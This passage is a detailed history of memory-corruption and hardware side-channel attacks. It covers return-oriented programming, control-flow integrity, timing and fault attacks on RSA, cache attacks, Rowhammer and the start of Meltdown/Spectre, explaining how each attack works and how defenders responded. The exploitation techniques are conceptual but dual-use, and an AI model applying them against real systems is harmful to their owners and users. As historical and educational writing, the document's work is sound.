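By 2001 a Linux patch called PaX had made all data areas non-executable, not just the stack. It also loaded libraries at a position chosen at random from about 65,000 each time a program started. Wojtczuk, writing as Nergal (2001), responded in Phrack with *Advanced return-into-lib(c) exploits (PaX case study)*, which showed how to chain any number of library functions and discussed weaknesses in the randomization. He acknowledged that others had already published some of these ideas, but said their work was scattered and usually platform-specific. Judging by posts on security lists, he wrote, the information was "by no means the common knowledge". He also expected the techniques to work against protection built into hardware.

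AMD's 64-bit processors had such protection, and by accident they also blocked ordinary return-into-libc attacks. Programs on the older x86 chips passed values to functions on the stack, which the attacker controlled, but 64-bit programs by convention passed the first few values in registers, the processor's own small storage slots. Krahmer (2005), in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*, overcame this by first returning into short pieces of code that happened to move values from the stack into registers. His chain then called a library function as before. Krahmer, who worked at the Linux company SUSE, described the technique as "probably not entirely new" and cited McDonald. He saw no reason why it should not work on other processors.

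### What Shacham added

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) explains that specialists had two reasons to think W^X still weakened attackers. A return-into-libc attack seemed able only to call one function after another, without branching. It also depended on particular functions, so the maintainers of libc could perhaps remove the dangerous ones.

Shacham's attack called no functions, so removing functions from libc would not stop it. He combined fragments of two or three instructions into what he called gadgets, each of which did one basic job, such as fetching a value from memory or adding two numbers. The processor's position in the list on the stack determines which fragment runs next, so a gadget that shifts this position when, for example, some value is zero works as an "if". Shifting the position backwards repeats an earlier part of the list. Together the gadgets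 were Turing-complete, meaning that they could express any computation a computer can perform, given enough time and memory.

Many of the fragments were instructions that no programmer or compiler had written. Instructions on x86 vary in length and have no separators between them, so a processor that starts reading in the middle of one may find a different, valid instruction. Shacham compares them to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find "head" inside "the address". In the part of libc that Shacham counted, the byte that means "return" occurred 5,483 times in 975,626 bytes, or about once every 178 bytes. Only 3,429 of these were real return instructions, and the rest, more than a third, were parts of something else.

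He concluded that a compiler could avoid producing many of the accidental returns, with some loss of speed and simplicity, but an attacker could still start in the middle of an instruction and continue to a genuine return. The compiler would also have to eliminate three other forms of the return instruction.

From this work Shacham drew what he called his thesis, that in any sufficiently large body of x86 code, an attacker who controls the stack will find enough useful fragments to perform arbitrary computation. It was a conjecture, since he did not say how large was sufficient. His evidence was a complete set of gadgets from one version of one library and a preliminary look at Microsoft's C library that "seemed promising".

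### The x86 objection

Shacham himself first claimed that the technique depended on quirks of x86. He wrote in his abstract that the work uses the properties of the x86 instruction set "in an essential way", and he stated his thesis only for x86. He pointed out that the accidental instructions would not exist on MIPS, where all instructions have the same length and start at fixed positions. But he also suspected that the deliberate endings of functions might supply enough fragments by themselves.

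Shacham listed some open questions in a guest lecture for Savage's security course, and two graduate students, Erik Buchanan and Ryan Roemer, took them up as a class project. The project led to *When Good Instructions Go Bad* (2008), which the students wrote with Shacham and Savage. They chose SPARC because it had none of the properties that Shacham had relied on. Every SPARC instruction is four bytes long, and the processor cannot start reading in the middle of one.

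The students therefore used only real instructions at the ends of real functions. The Solaris C library, at about 1.3 megabytes, had more than 4,000 such endings. SPARC also switches to a different set of registers whenever a function returns, which made it hard to pass results from one fragment to the next, so the students kept the attack's variables in memory. Their gadgets were again Turing-complete, which suggested that the accidental instructions of x86 made the attack easier but were not necessary for it.

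The paper also answered the objection that such attacks were too laborious to worry about. The students wrote a compiler that translated a simple programming language into chains of gadgets. Roemer and colleagues report that the first version of one SPARC exploit took more than 12 hours to build by hand, and that the compiler cut this to about 15 minutes. In a longer demonstration, they made the attacked program sort ten random numbers using 381 borrowed code fragments. Sorting requires loops and comparisons, which people had thought this kind of attack could not perform.

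Buchanan and colleagues don't name anyone who held these doubts, so it is hard to tell how common they were. The doubts were plainly reasonable after the 2007 paper. The new paper describes the attack as more general and more threatening than "the author [Shacham] appreciated".

In a talk at the Black Hat security conference that year, the group widened the thesis to any sufficiently large codebase that lacks control-flow integrity, a defence discussed below. Other researchers soon built similar attacks for ARM, PowerPC and the small AVR processors in embedded devices. These attacks are good evidence for the wider thesis but don't prove it. One defence from 2010, G-Free, used a special compiler to produce programs without usable fragments. Roemer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had broken the more comprehensive defences of this kind. A large program can therefore resist the attack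 if its makers design it to.

### Defences that watched for returns

Other defenders looked for signs of the attack while a program was running. A chain of gadgets executes a return every few instructions, far more often than ordinary code, and its returns do not match earlier function calls. Several groups built tools that each detected one of these signs.

Shacham had already mentioned in 2007 that some fragments ending in instructions other than returns would also work. In February 2010, *Escape From Return-Oriented Programming* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2010) demonstrated an attack on x86 that replaced returns with other sequences that fetch an address and jump to it. In April, Bletsch, Jiang and Freeh (2010) reached a related result in *Jump-Oriented Programming*, which aimed to avoid the reliance on the stack and the runs of consecutive gadgets that defenders were using to recognize attacks.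 By October, Checkoway, Davi and colleagues (2010) had Turing-complete sets of gadgets for both x86 Linux and ARM Android, described in *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*.

Davi, Sadeghi and Winandy, three of the researchers on that last paper, also built a defence, *ROPdefender*, published in 2011. They claimed only that it could detect "conventional" attacks, the ones based on return instructions. The tool was still useful, because the attacks then in circulation were of that kind. But the return instruction had turned out to be no more essential than the accidental instructions of x86, because a processor offers several ways to get from one fragment to the next.

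### Voting machines, phones and the practical objection

An attacker can easily get around W^X on an ordinary computer without Turing-complete return-oriented programming. Programs sometimes need to create new code, so the operating system lets them ask for a region of memory to become executable. An attacker can use a short chain of borrowed functions to make that request and then run their own code. Roemer and colleagues acknowledge that on such machines Turing-completeness without added code is "irrelevant as a practical matter", but it matters on machines where nobody can change the memory permissions.

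The Sequoia AVC Advantage, an American direct-recording electronic (DRE) voting machine designed in the early 1980s, kept its software in read-only memory, and its hardware blocked instructions from anywhere else. This met the requirement of W^X more strictly than any desktop system did. *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) showed that return-oriented programming, invented a quarter of a century after the machine was designed, could still make it misbehave in arbitrary ways, including changing the outcome of an election. The attack involved inserting a memory cartridge with specially prepared contents. The team's slides quote a critic who objected that giving testers a machine's source code was "unrealistic and dangerous", but the team had worked without the source code.

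Apple's iPhone also had fixed permissions, and a contestant at the 2010 Pwn2Own hacking competition used return-oriented programming to copy its database of text messages. ROPdefender also mentions attacks on Adobe Acrobat. Also in 2010, the makers of Immunity Debugger, a commercial tool for security testers, added support for building return-oriented programming chains.

Randomization was a stronger practical obstacle than W^X, because an attacker who does not know where the fragments are cannot list their addresses. But systems of the time moved each library as a single block. If another flaw, such as a format string bug that printed part of the stack, revealed one address inside a library, the attacker could calculate the rest. *Eternal War in Memory* (2014), a survey of memory attacks and defences, still lists return-oriented programming among the methods that worked against all the protections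 then in wide use.

### The complaint that practitioners already knew

Hackers who had followed BugTraq and Phrack could fairly say that the academics had arrived late. Roemer and colleagues address this complaint in a section titled "What Is Not Our Contribution". They trace the reuse of existing code to Solar Designer in 1997, and the use of short fragments alongside functions to Newsham in the same year. They credit McDonald, Newsham and Nergal with chaining functions. Gerardo Richarte (Gera) had shown in 2000 and 2001 how such an attack could loop, so the belief that it could only run in a straight line was already partly wrong when Shacham described it.

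The name made the dispute worse because, by 2009, many researchers were using "return-oriented programming" for every attack that reuses existing code, including the one from 1997. Roemer and colleagues reply that under this definition they did not invent the technique, and that for attacks on ordinary computers the earlier hackers are the ones "who should get the credit, not we".

The complaint is right about the method and its everyday use, but Shacham's result was more general than the earlier exploits. A single exploit shows that one defence fails on one machine, and it usually suggests a repair. Solar Designer moved the libraries, PaX randomized them, and others proposed removing functions. After each new exploit, defenders could reasonably hope that the next repair would be enough. Shacham's result ruled out a whole group of repairs in advance, because it did not depend on any particular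 function. The SPARC paper then ruled out repairs to the x86 instruction set.

Krahmer came close to the general view in 2005. He wrote that as long as buffer overflows happen, there will be a way to control the application, because much of what an attacker needs is already inside it. He had a working example and believed it would generalize, but he had not shown how to build an arbitrary computation. His chain still ended in a call to a library function, so defenders could have blocked it by removing that function.

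W^X remains useful despite the general result, and operating systems still enforce it. It stops the simplest attacks and forces attackers to learn more about their target, much as Solar Designer had said of his patch, and it works well with randomization. But the result showed that preventing attackers from injecting code does not prevent them from carrying out their own computations.

### Weird machines

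Sergey Bratus and four colleagues later offered a theory of why such attacks should be expected. *Exploit Programming* (2011) describes an exploit as a program for a "weird machine", an unplanned computer inside the target. The attacker's input is the program, and the target's own code supplies the instructions. Bratus and his colleagues drew much of their evidence from the same hacker publications that the academic papers had been slow to credit.

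Thomas Dullien, who had reviewed Krahmer's paper under the name Halvar Flake, made the idea more exact in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). A programmer has in mind an ideal machine with a limited set of states, such as "waiting for a password" and "logged in". The real computer imitates that machine, but its memory can hold far more combinations of values than the ideal machine has states. A combination is a weird state if it neither corresponds to an intended state nor occurs as a brief step between one intended state and the next.

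Suppose a flaw puts the computer into a weird state w₀. The program does not stop, because its instructions apply to whatever values they find. If δ stands for what the code does to a state when it receives an input, and the attacker sends the inputs i₁, i₂ and so on, then

w₁ = δ(w₀, i₁), w₂ = δ(w₁, i₂), …

The programmer wrote the transition function δ only for intended states, so nobody planned what it does in weird states. In those states, the program acts as a second machine, which the attacker programs by choosing the inputs. The exploit succeeds if the sequence of inputs leads to a state that breaks a security rule.

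In return-oriented programming, the weird state is a stack full of addresses that no function call put there, and the program's code continues to use them as return addresses. On this view the technique is no longer surprising, since a large program applies so many different operations to its memory that some combination is likely to be useful to an attacker. The same reasoning applies to format strings, whose directives can also act as instructions for an unplanned machine.

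The theory allows for flaws that cannot be exploited. Dullien compared two versions of a small program that stores secrets, and allowed the attacker to flip a single bit of its memory. The version that kept its secrets in a linked list was exploitable, but he proved that the version with a plain array was not. Such proofs are difficult for much larger programs, so for most software the theory supports the cautious assumption that a flaw that corrupts memory is probably exploitable, even if nobody has yet shown how.

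### Control-flow integrity and shadow stacks

With no single faulty product to repair, the lasting response to return-oriented programming came from the people who make compilers, operating systems and processors.

Martín Abadi and three colleagues had proposed the main idea, control-flow integrity, in 2005, two years before Shacham's paper. A program often calculates where to jump next while it is running. For each such jump s, a tool works out in advance the set T(s) of destinations that the program's design allows. Before the program jumps from s to a destination t, it checks that

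t ∈ T(s).

A chain of gadgets usually needs to jump into the middle of functions, and T(s) doesn't include those locations. The check doesn't need to recognize malicious code or count returns, so it addresses the assumption that Shacham had shown to be false. Roemer and colleagues recommended the check for this reason. They also blamed part of the trouble with W^X on the lack of any proof of what it prevented.

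Exact checks slowed programs down and were hard to add to software made of separately built pieces. Developers therefore tried weaker checks that allowed more return destinations. A typical one let a return go to any place directly after a function call, whichever function was called. Two other defences, kBouncer and ROPecker, avoided most of the slowdown by inspecting a short record of recent jumps for patterns typical of an attack.

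These compromises did poorly when researchers tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked. In 2014, modified versions of real exploits got past both kBouncer and ROPecker, which had stopped the originals. The same methods applied to several of the weaker forms of control-flow integrity. The earlier evaluations were accurate but measured the wrong thing, because they used attacks that weren't designed to evade these defences. Greatly reducing the number of available fragments does not help much if enough remain to build a chain.

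Returns are hard to protect even with exact sets. If fifty parts of a program call the same function, T(s) for its return has fifty members, but only one is right at any given moment. A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of every return address in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. When a function returns, the processor compares the two copies and stops the program if they differ, so an attacker who overwrites the ordinary stack can no longer choose where a return goes.

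Intel published a design for shadow stacks in 2016, and processors with the feature went on sale in 2020, about sixteen years after Windows adopted W^X. Windows began to support it that year. Linux made it available to ordinary programs on x86 in October 2023 and added Arm's equivalent, the Guarded Control Stack, in January 2025. Late in 2025, Linux also became able to offer the x86 feature to virtual machines, which matters for cloud computing. Deployment is gradual because the processor, the operating system, the program and its libraries all have to support the feature. Developers also have to adapt some legitimate programs that rearrange their own stacks before they can use it.

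Shadow stacks protect only returns. Intel's design checks other jumps more loosely, requiring only that the destination be one the compiler has marked as a possible target. This makes attacks of the kind Bletsch and colleagues described harder but not impossible. Neither check covers an attack that changes only data and leaves the order of execution alone. For example, a shadow stack would not detect Twillman's change to ProFTPD's record of the current user, because every function would still return to the right place.

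## Timing attacks, fault attacks and Rowhammer, 1996 to 2016

Every attack described so far starts from a programmer's mistake, such as a missing length check or a misplaced template. From the mid-1990s, researchers showed that a program without any such mistake can still leak secrets, because the hardware it runs on behaves in ways the manual doesn't describe. A processor takes a measurable time to do each calculation, shares its caches between programs, and occasionally produces a wrong result. Engineers knew this and seldom denied it for long, but they argued about whether an attacker could exploit it.

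### The time a calculation takes

RSA, a widely used public-key system, lets the owner of a secret key sign and decrypt messages. The public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who finds p or q can calculate the secret key, so a direct attack on RSA seems to require factoring N, which is impractical when N is large.

Paul Kocher, an American cryptographer, found a way around the factoring. Kocher (1995), in *Announce*, told the Cypherpunks mailing list that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages, and that quite a few existing products were potentially at risk. In 1996 Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, gave the details. To use a key, a computer raises a number y to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after dividing by N:

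R = yˣ mod N.

To raise y to the power x, a simple program works through x one binary digit at a time. It squares a running value at every digit, and multiplies by y only where the digit is 1. Each multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. An attacker who has timed many messages guesses a digit and works out how long the steps up to that point should have taken for each message. Subtracting these times from the measured totals makes the totals vary less from message to message if the guess is right, and more if it is wrong.

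Kocher's method uses timing to recover a whole key. Specialists already knew that timing could leak information, but one might have expected it to reveal only a little, such as how many digits of the key are 1. Kocher calculated that 250 measurements on a 120-megahertz Pentium would favour the right guess about 84 percent of the time, and the figure in his trials was 88 percent. After a wrong guess, the later comparisons stop making sense, so the attacker can detect the error and go back.

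The obvious defence is to add random delays. Kocher showed that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise. If 1,000 measurements are enough when the timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, random delays with a standard deviation of one second raise the number to

1,000 × (1,000 / 10)² = 10,000,000.

He thought that most attackers could not gather that many, but that ten million was still a poor safety margin by cryptographic standards. He recommended blinding instead, in which the computer multiplies each input by a secret random number before the calculation and removes the effect afterwards. The attacker then does not know which number the computer is working on.

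### A web server half a mile away

For seven years researchers applied timing attacks only to devices such as smart cards, which are plastic cards with a small processor that holds a secret key. In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, Brumley and Boneh (2003) write that people generally believed web servers were safe because a server's many simultaneous processes would mask the time of any single decryption. People also did not expect the attack to work through several routers.

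This confidence also had a technical basis. OpenSSL, the library that most secure web servers used, made RSA up to four times faster by splitting each calculation into one part for p and another for q. Kocher's original attack does not work against that method, and he had described his own ideas for attacking it as theoretical.

Brumley and Boneh found that OpenSSL's decryption time changed abruptly as the input passed a multiple of q, one of the two secret primes in the server's RSA key. A client could therefore send numbers on either side of a guess, compare the response times, and learn whether q was higher or lower. Repeating this revealed q one bit at a time, and the upper half of the bits was enough to calculate the rest.

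The difference was only about 0.05 percent of the running time, so they averaged over many requests. For each of 256 digits they compared two guesses, using 400 neighbouring numbers for each guess and timing every number seven times:

256 × 2 × 400 × 7 = 1,433,600 requests.

The attack revealed a 1,024-bit key in about two hours. In the hardest test, the server was in another building about half a mile away, behind three routers and several switches. Repeated sampling removed most of the network's noise, as Kocher's square rule would suggest. The attack also worked between two virtual machines on one computer, which are supposed to be isolated from each other.

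Brumley and Boneh attacked their own server on a campus network and refuted the belief that ordinary server activity and a few routers were enough protection. Because the experiment was confined to that network, it did not show that the attack would work across the internet. They estimated that the attack needed a network whose delays varied by less than a millisecond.

Developers also had reason to distrust their own tests. Adding six do-nothing instructions to the test program shifted the rest of the code in memory, which reversed the sign of the time difference for one digit. An unrelated patch may therefore create a leak in code where a developer had measured none.

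Blinding stopped the attack but reduced speed by 2 to 10 percent. Mozilla's library already used it. OpenSSL offered it as an option, but common applications left it off. After the experiment, OpenSSL and several other libraries turned it on by default. Blinding had been public since 1996, but developers had lacked a reason to think that it concerned them.

### One wrong answer

Hardware errors can expose a key even faster. Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton worked this out at Bellcore, the research laboratory of the American regional telephone companies. Their argument applies to the same two-part method that OpenSSL used. Suppose a device signs a message m and makes an error in the part for p, but not in the part for q. If e is the public number that anyone can use to check signatures, the faulty signature s satisfies the check for q and fails it for p. The difference

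sᵉ − m

is then a multiple of q but not of p. The greatest common divisor of this difference and N is q, and a computer can find it almost instantly. The size of the key makes no difference, and neither does the kind of error. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults*, which they presented in 1997, called this a "theoretical model". They had not damaged any cards.

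Bellcore announced the result on 25 September, before the paper was out, in a press release titled *Now, Smart Cards Can Leak Secrets* (1996). Bellcore blamed "a serious flaw in the assumptions made by manufacturers". The New York Times reported the story the next day. In a version that the Roanoke Times reprinted as *Potential Security Flaw Seen in `Smart' Card* (1996), the researchers suggested that a criminal might cause the error with radiation, or simply with a microwave oven.

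The card industry was then preparing large trials of electronic cash, and American Banker's *Card Frontiers* collected its replies to the Bellcore paper. Michael Keegan, chief executive of the electronic cash company Mondex, had reviewed the paper and said its assumptions did not apply to his product. Joseph Schuler of the card maker Schlumberger wished the researchers would prove their theory "before they go to the press". Chris Jarman of MasterCard objected to the word "tamperproof", because the industry claimed only that its cards were tamper-resistant. William Hugh Murray, a security consultant at Deloitte & Touche, accepted that a laboratory like Bellcore could breach a card, but asked whether a criminal could do it cheaply enough to make a profit.

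Several critics also questioned Bellcore's motives, because it sold security testing. In Nextgov's *Bellcore* (1996), a marketing director at RSA Data Security, the company behind the algorithm, called the announcement a "publicity stunt". The chief executive of the card maker Micro Card Technologies accused Bellcore of "creating smoke and mirrors", but a marketing executive there said that the company's cards were always under attack and that it was developing a new security architecture in response.

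The complaint about publicity was fair, since in late November IEEE Cipher (1996), a newsletter for security researchers, noted that the Bellcore paper still seemed to be available only as a press release. But Bellcore's reassurance that the method did not apply to secret-key systems such as DES, which most smart cards used, had already proved wrong. Within weeks, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had extended the method to DES, and Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn had described a successful attack on a card then in circulation, though it used a different kind of tampering.

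RSA's scientists were more receptive than its marketing director. In *Comments on Some New Attacks on Cryptographic Devices*, Kaliski and Robshaw (1997) pointed out that card makers had known for some time about tampering with a card's voltage or clock, and that many cards had circuits to detect it. Earlier attacks of this sort had to disrupt the card's control logic at a specific moment, but they wrote that almost any error could now help the attacker. They recommended that a device check each signature before releasing it, which takes very little time for RSA signatures. OpenSSL was making such a check by 2003.

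The inventors did not exaggerate the practical danger in their own papers. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, still described the attacks as "currently theoretical" and knew of no published physical experiments. They thought sensors probably made inducing a useful error in a smart card cost more than the attacker would gain. They worried more about accidents, such as a rare computer error at an authority that issues website certificates, because one faulty certificate could reveal the authority's key to anyone who saw it.

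### Hyper-threading, 2005

Intel's hyper-threading lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once, so software sees two processors. The two streams share the core's caches. Colin Percival, a student at Oxford and a contributor to the FreeBSD operating system, realized that one program could therefore watch another through the cache side channel described earlier. The watching program fills the cache with its own data and then reads it back. A slow read means that the other program has just pushed some of that data out.

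In *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit*, Percival tried this on OpenSSL, which by then used blinding to hide the input. The sequence of squarings and multiplications still depended on the key. From one signature, Percival's program obtained an average of 310 of the 512 bits in each half of the secret exponent, and just over half is enough to factor N easily. Brumley and Boneh had needed more than a million requests. But Percival had kept other activity on the machine to a minimum and made sure that the two programs ran side by side. He wrote that an attacker might need several attempts without these steps.

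Percival told the FreeBSD security team about the flaw at the end of 2004 and contacted Intel and other vendors from late February 2005. He announced the flaw on 13 May 2005 and released the paper fifteen hours later. Before the paper came out, Micsko (2005), in *Hyper-Threading Vulnerability*, asked the Linux kernel mailing list whether Linux was affected. Jeff Garzik, a kernel developer, replied that he could see no evidence of a problem and complained about people who announce a flaw but keep the details secret. Daniel Jacobowitz, who had corrected the faulty WU-FTPD fix five years earlier, had read the paper before its release. He disagreed with Percival about the severity but called the flaw "definitely a legitimate issue".

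After the paper was published, people argued about whether the attack was practical and who should fix the problem. Andy Isaacson praised the work but doubted that the attack would succeed on a busy machine, where the attacker cannot choose to share a core with the victim. He put the chance of sharing one at one in three on a fully loaded machine with two hyper-threaded cores. Andi Kleen wrote that this was "not a kernel problem, but a user space problem", meaning that developers of cryptographic software should fix it. He compared turning off hyper-threading to throwing out the baby with the bath water.

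Linus Torvalds joined in three days later, writing that the approach was interesting but "neither new nor HT-specific", and that he would be "really surprised" if anybody made a real attack out of it. Percival had also shown that two cooperating programs could use the cache to pass data to each other secretly, at about 400 kilobytes a second. Torvalds wrote that "nobody cares" about this covert channel. In 2018, Meltdown and Spectre used the cache in much the same way to leak secrets that a processor had read in error.

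Intel took a similar position. Its spokesman Howard High told Spooner (*Student Raises the Specter of an Attack on Intel Chips*, 2005) that the attack "would work". Intel had also tested competitors' chips and found that those with the same kind of sharing were affected. But High argued that an attacker would already have to be inside the system, where easier attacks were available. Intel had no immediate plans to change its chips. In The Register's *Intel SMT vulnerability 'not critical'* (2005), the company promised a fix in updates to Windows and Linux. SC Media's *Intel soothes hyperthreading hack fear* reported High as saying that people had known about timing exploits since the mid-1990s.

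High's argument about intruders holds only if everyone with an account on a machine is trusted. That was true of home computers but not of servers on which a company rented space to many customers, and Percival had said that the flaw mainly concerned servers. It was also a weak defence to say that timing attacks were old, since designers had reason to guard against a known danger.

Intel favored fixing the problem in both operating systems and cryptographic software, while Kleen favored fixing it in cryptographic software alone. Percival wanted operating system developers to act first because they could do so fastest, followed by chip designers and cryptographers. FreeBSD released a kernel patch, Ubuntu turned hyper-threading off by default, and Red Hat made OpenSSL's calculation follow a more regular pattern. Percival thought Red Hat's change stopped his attack but not others like it. A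 complete software fix would require the program to access memory in the same order whatever the key, and OpenSSL's arithmetic code alone contained more than a thousand "if" statements.

### Memory that changes by itself

Timing and cache attacks only read secrets. Rowhammer changes data, and it does so in memory that the attacker's program never touches.

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, some neighbouring cells lose their charge and their bits flip. These flips became easier to cause as manufacturers packed the cells closer together.

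Memory makers had long treated disturbance between memory cells as a reliability problem, to be handled with better insulation and factory testing. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, says that the industry knew about Rowhammer by 2012 but nobody had published a thorough study. His group had built equipment for testing memory chips and began such a study that summer.

In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues reported causing errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested from the three major manufacturers. They also produced errors on ordinary computers with a simple program that had no special privileges, and suggested that an attacker could build on it to take control of a system.

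The computer architecture conference MICRO rejected the Rowhammer paper in 2013. The group tested more chips and strengthened the section on defences. Another conference, ISCA, accepted the paper in 2014, although two of the six reviewers voted against it. Mutlu says only that they had "interesting reasons", so it is unclear whether they doubted the effect, its novelty or its importance.

In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, of Google's Project Zero security team, published the first working Rowhammer exploit. Operating systems keep tables in memory that record which regions each program may use. If the right bit in such a table flips, a program can gain access to other programs' memory and eventually to the whole machine. Seaborn and Dullien showed that an ordinary program on Linux could do this. Dullien later developed the theory of weird machines described above. His proof considers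 an attacker who can flip a single bit, and Rowhammer is a realistic way to do that.

The exploit mattered because a fault that is negligible for reliability can be serious for security. Reliability engineers consider how often normal use will cause an error, and normal programs rarely open one row many thousands of times in a fraction of a second. An attacker does so deliberately, and can search for the cells that flip most easily. Rowhammer also removed the main practical objection to the Bellcore result, that an attacker needed physical access to the device to cause an error. By 2023 researchers had used Rowhammer errors to recover the signing keys of secure internet connections.

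### Repairs that did not last

Nobody could replace the memory already in use, so almost all computer makers refreshed it more often, which costs speed and energy. Apple credited the 2014 paper when it did so. Intel adopted a method similar to one that Kim and colleagues had proposed, in which the memory controller sometimes refreshes a row's neighbours at random. Suppose it does this with probability r each time a program opens the row. The chance that k openings pass without a refresh is

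(1 − r)ᵏ.

With r = 0.001 and k = 100,000, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁴³. The modules in the 2014 study needed more than 100,000 openings before a bit flipped. But Mutlu reports that about 10,000 can be enough on newer chips, and at k = 10,000 the chance is about 1 in 22,000, which is little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The controller then has to refresh more often, which adds overhead.

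Memory makers built their own protection into the next generation of chips, DDR4, and claimed that these chips were free of Rowhammer. They kept the designs secret, so outsiders could not check the claim until they had reverse-engineered the chips. In 2020 Mutlu and other researchers defeated the protection with an attack called TRRespass, which opens many rows instead of one or two. The following year Mutlu's group showed how to work out the hidden protection in every chip they tested and bypass it. SK Hynix and Samsung published papers on their defences only in 2023, nine years after the original study.

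In 2024 the industry's standards body, JEDEC, added a more precise defence to the standard for DDR5, the current generation of memory. Each chip can count how often a program opens each row and signal that it needs time to refresh the neighbouring rows when the count gets too high. These counters cannot be added to modules sold earlier. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google described Phoenix, an attack that caused errors in all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested and gave them full control of an ordinary desktop computer. For machines already in use, they recommended refreshing the memory three times as often, the same kind of remedy that computer makers had used in 2015.

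## Speculative execution, 1995 to today

In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the processors of most computers and phones then in use. Each lets a program read secrets it should not be able to read, such as passwords held by the operating system or by another program. The attacks combine the cache side channel that Percival had used in 2005 with speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early, on a guess, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. Intel's PC processors had worked this way since the Pentium Pro of 1995. For more than twenty years their designers, and nearly everyone who studied their security, assumed that discarded work had no observable effect.

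### How discarded work leaves a trace

Programs are full of branches, where the next instruction depends on some value. If that value has to come from main memory, it may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. Instead of waiting, a speculating processor saves a checkpoint of its registers, predicts which path the program will take based on what happened at that branch before, and continues along that path. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time. Otherwise, it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path.

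Processors also run instructions out of order. While one instruction waits for data, the processor starts later ones whose data is ready, but it makes their results official only in program order. If the earlier instruction turns out to be forbidden, the processor discards the later ones' results. In 1967, Robert Tomasulo of IBM described a way to run instructions out of order, and later designers added the step that makes results official in order. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "transient" for instructions that the processor runs but whose results it discards.

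The clean-up covers only the state that the processor's manual promises to programmers, meaning the registers and the contents of memory. Let A stand for this official state and M for everything else, including what the cache holds. A wrong guess and its correction then take the processor from

(A, M) to (A, M′).

The processor's official state is restored, but if a transient instruction read something from memory, the cache still holds a copy. If the location of that read depended on a secret, the cache's contents depend on it too, and a program that times its own reads can work out which location is cached.

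In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) showed that an instruction that officially never ran could still leave a measurable trace. They placed the instruction after an error that should have stopped the program, and used a harmless number, 84, to determine which of 256 pages of memory it would read. When they timed access to all 256 pages, only page 84 was fast.

In *Bygone, forgotten, over?*, Werner Haas, one of the discoverers of Meltdown, compares the processor to a factory. Quality control at the end of the line scraps every faulty product, so customers receive only what they ordered. But somebody who watches the deliveries of raw material can still work out what was scrapped.

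### Meltdown and Spectre

The kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own memory that ordinary programs may not read. Operating systems used to map this memory into every program's address space to make switching between programs and the kernel fast, and they relied on the processor to block access. On Linux and OS X, the mapping included all of the machine's physical memory.

Meltdown defeats the refusal. On a vulnerable processor, a program that reads kernel memory gets an error, but later instructions may already have used the forbidden value and left a trace of it in the cache. Lipp and colleagues read memory in this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying 16 gigabytes would take

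16,000,000 / 503 ≈ 31,800 seconds,

or about nine hours, while a single password takes well under a millisecond. The attacker does not need to know what software the victim runs. The attack worked on Intel processors going back to at least 2010.

A Spectre attack makes the victim's own program briefly run the wrong instructions, which read only memory that the program is allowed to read. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before it reads the entry. A programmer in 2017 would have seen no mistake in this code. After many valid requests, the processor expects the check to succeed. When an invalid request arrives, the processor may therefore read past the end of the list, where the program keeps its secrets, before the check is complete. The processor discards the read once the check fails, but the cache has already changed.

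In a second form of Spectre, the attacker makes the processor mispredict the destination of a jump, so that the victim transiently runs a fragment of its own code that the attacker has picked. Kocher and colleagues took this idea, and the term "gadget" for such a fragment, from return-oriented programming, but their attack does not require an overflow or any other flaw in the victim. They demonstrated Spectre on processors from Intel and AMD and on ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. They also wrote a JavaScript version that read the memory of the browser running it.

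### What was known by 2016

The earliest warning that people now cite is *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995), presented that May, some months before the Pentium Pro went on sale. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) describes it as a warning about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. Specifically, the paper warned of a covert timing channel, which needs two cooperating programs, whereas Meltdown and Spectre take data from a victim that isn't cooperating. Sibert and colleagues also complained that specialists examined hardware protection far less closely than software, and that the growing complexity of hardware made this hard to justify. This broader argument has held up better, although they did not predict the kind of attack that was later found.

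According to Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, Percival's 2005 paper on hyper-threading already discussed the risk of combining speculative execution with shared caches and the other features that Meltdown and Spectre would need. Randal is fairly lenient with the designers of earlier decades, who measured only speed because they had finished the main work long before anybody considered such attacks, but she finds no such excuse for their successors.

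The next steps came from attacks on a less valuable target, the kernel's location in memory. Operating systems had begun to randomize this location, as they already did for libraries. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR* (Hund, Willems and Holz, 2013) showed how to recover the kernel's layout by timing. When an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does considerable work before blocking the read, and the time this takes depends on what is at that address. The method revealed where things were in the kernel but not their contents. It worked on four x86 processors, under both Windows and Linux.

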